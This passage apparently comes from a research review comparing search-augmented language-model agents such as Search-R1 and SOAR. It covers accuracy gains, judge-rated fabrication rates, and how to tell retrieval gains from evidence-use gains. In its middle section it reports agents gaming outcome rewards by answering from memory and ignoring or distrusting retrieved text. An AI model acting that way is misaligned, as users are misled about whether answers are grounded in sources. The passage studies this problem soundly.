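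On the seven datasets, the 3B model averaged 41.4%, against 38.6% for AutoRefine, the best competitor. The 7B model averaged 44.8%, against 42.5%. These gains are 2.8 and 2.3 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues report as relative gains of 7.3% and 5.4%.

They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each model's reasoning rested on the information supplied to it. These are the shares that did not:

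| System (3B) | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.6% | 24.1% | 16.1% |
| SOAR without the source reward | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| SOAR | 1.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

Part of this fall may come from how fabrication is defined. SOAR places the model's recollections in the same block as the retrieved passages, and the judge checks whether the reasoning depends on that block. A remembered fact that would count as fabricated for Search-R1 can therefore count as grounded for SOAR. More than half of the fall occurred without the source reward, which fits this explanation, though separating the sources may also have made the agent more careful.

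The outcome reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour because it rewards correct answers whether or not the retrieved text supports them. The table also shows that only about one in thirteen of Search-R1's correct answers lacked this support.

Misleading evidence can make this worse. Huang and colleagues replaced the right evidence with misleading text for 5% of the training questions, choosing ones the model could answer from memory, so that it earned the reward by ignoring the text. Search-R1's average accuracy fell from 41.5% to 37.6%, and SOAR's from 44.8% to 42.9%. Agents seem to learn to distrust their search results from a few bad examples, and labelling the sources reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

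### Which factor the gains came from

A final score can't show whether training improved r or u. Rearranging the accounting identity gives:

accuracy − v = r·(u − v)

Even if v is known, the score determines only the product on the right. The 3B model in the BRIDGE comparison scored 14.9% without documents, which can stand in for v. With that value, the product rises from 0.195 for VT-Search to 0.266 for BRIDGE. If r was 0.5 for VT-Search, BRIDGE could have reached the same final score either by raising r to 0.68 with u still at 0.54, or by raising u to 0.68 with r still at 0.5.

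| System | What its results measure besides final scores | Does this separate r from u? |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Nothing about the evidence found | No |
| CoSearch | How often the ranker's top five include a passage with the answer | Only r, approximately |
| BRIDGE | Nothing about the evidence found | No |
| SEEDS | How often the agent opens a listed passage containing the answer | Only the step between search and reading |
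| SOAR | How often the reasoning rests on the supplied information | No, it concerns the source of the answer |

None of the five papers reports accuracy separately for questions with and without sufficient evidence. CoSearch comes closest, because its ranking measure and final score rose together during training. Better retrieval is therefore a likely cause of the gain, but the agent was being trained at the same time and may also have improved at using the evidence.

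The measure in SEEDS has a narrower use. It tracks how often an agent admitted a passage containing the answer when one was among the ten results. The agents with previews did so 14% and 28% more often, in relative terms, than the plain agent that chose how many top results to read. Liu and colleagues point out that the measure counts passages that mention the answer by accident and misses linking passages. It also doesn't measure how often the agent answered correctly after opening the right passage.

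Researchers who train a retriever and an agent together could separate the two effects without labelling any evidence by running the trained agent with the old retriever, and the old agent with the trained retriever, on the same questions. If the trained retriever helps the old agent as much as it helps the new one, most of the gain comes from the search. If it helps only the agent trained alongside it, the gain depends on how well the two work together, and the rule for choosing between r and u no longer gives a clear answer.
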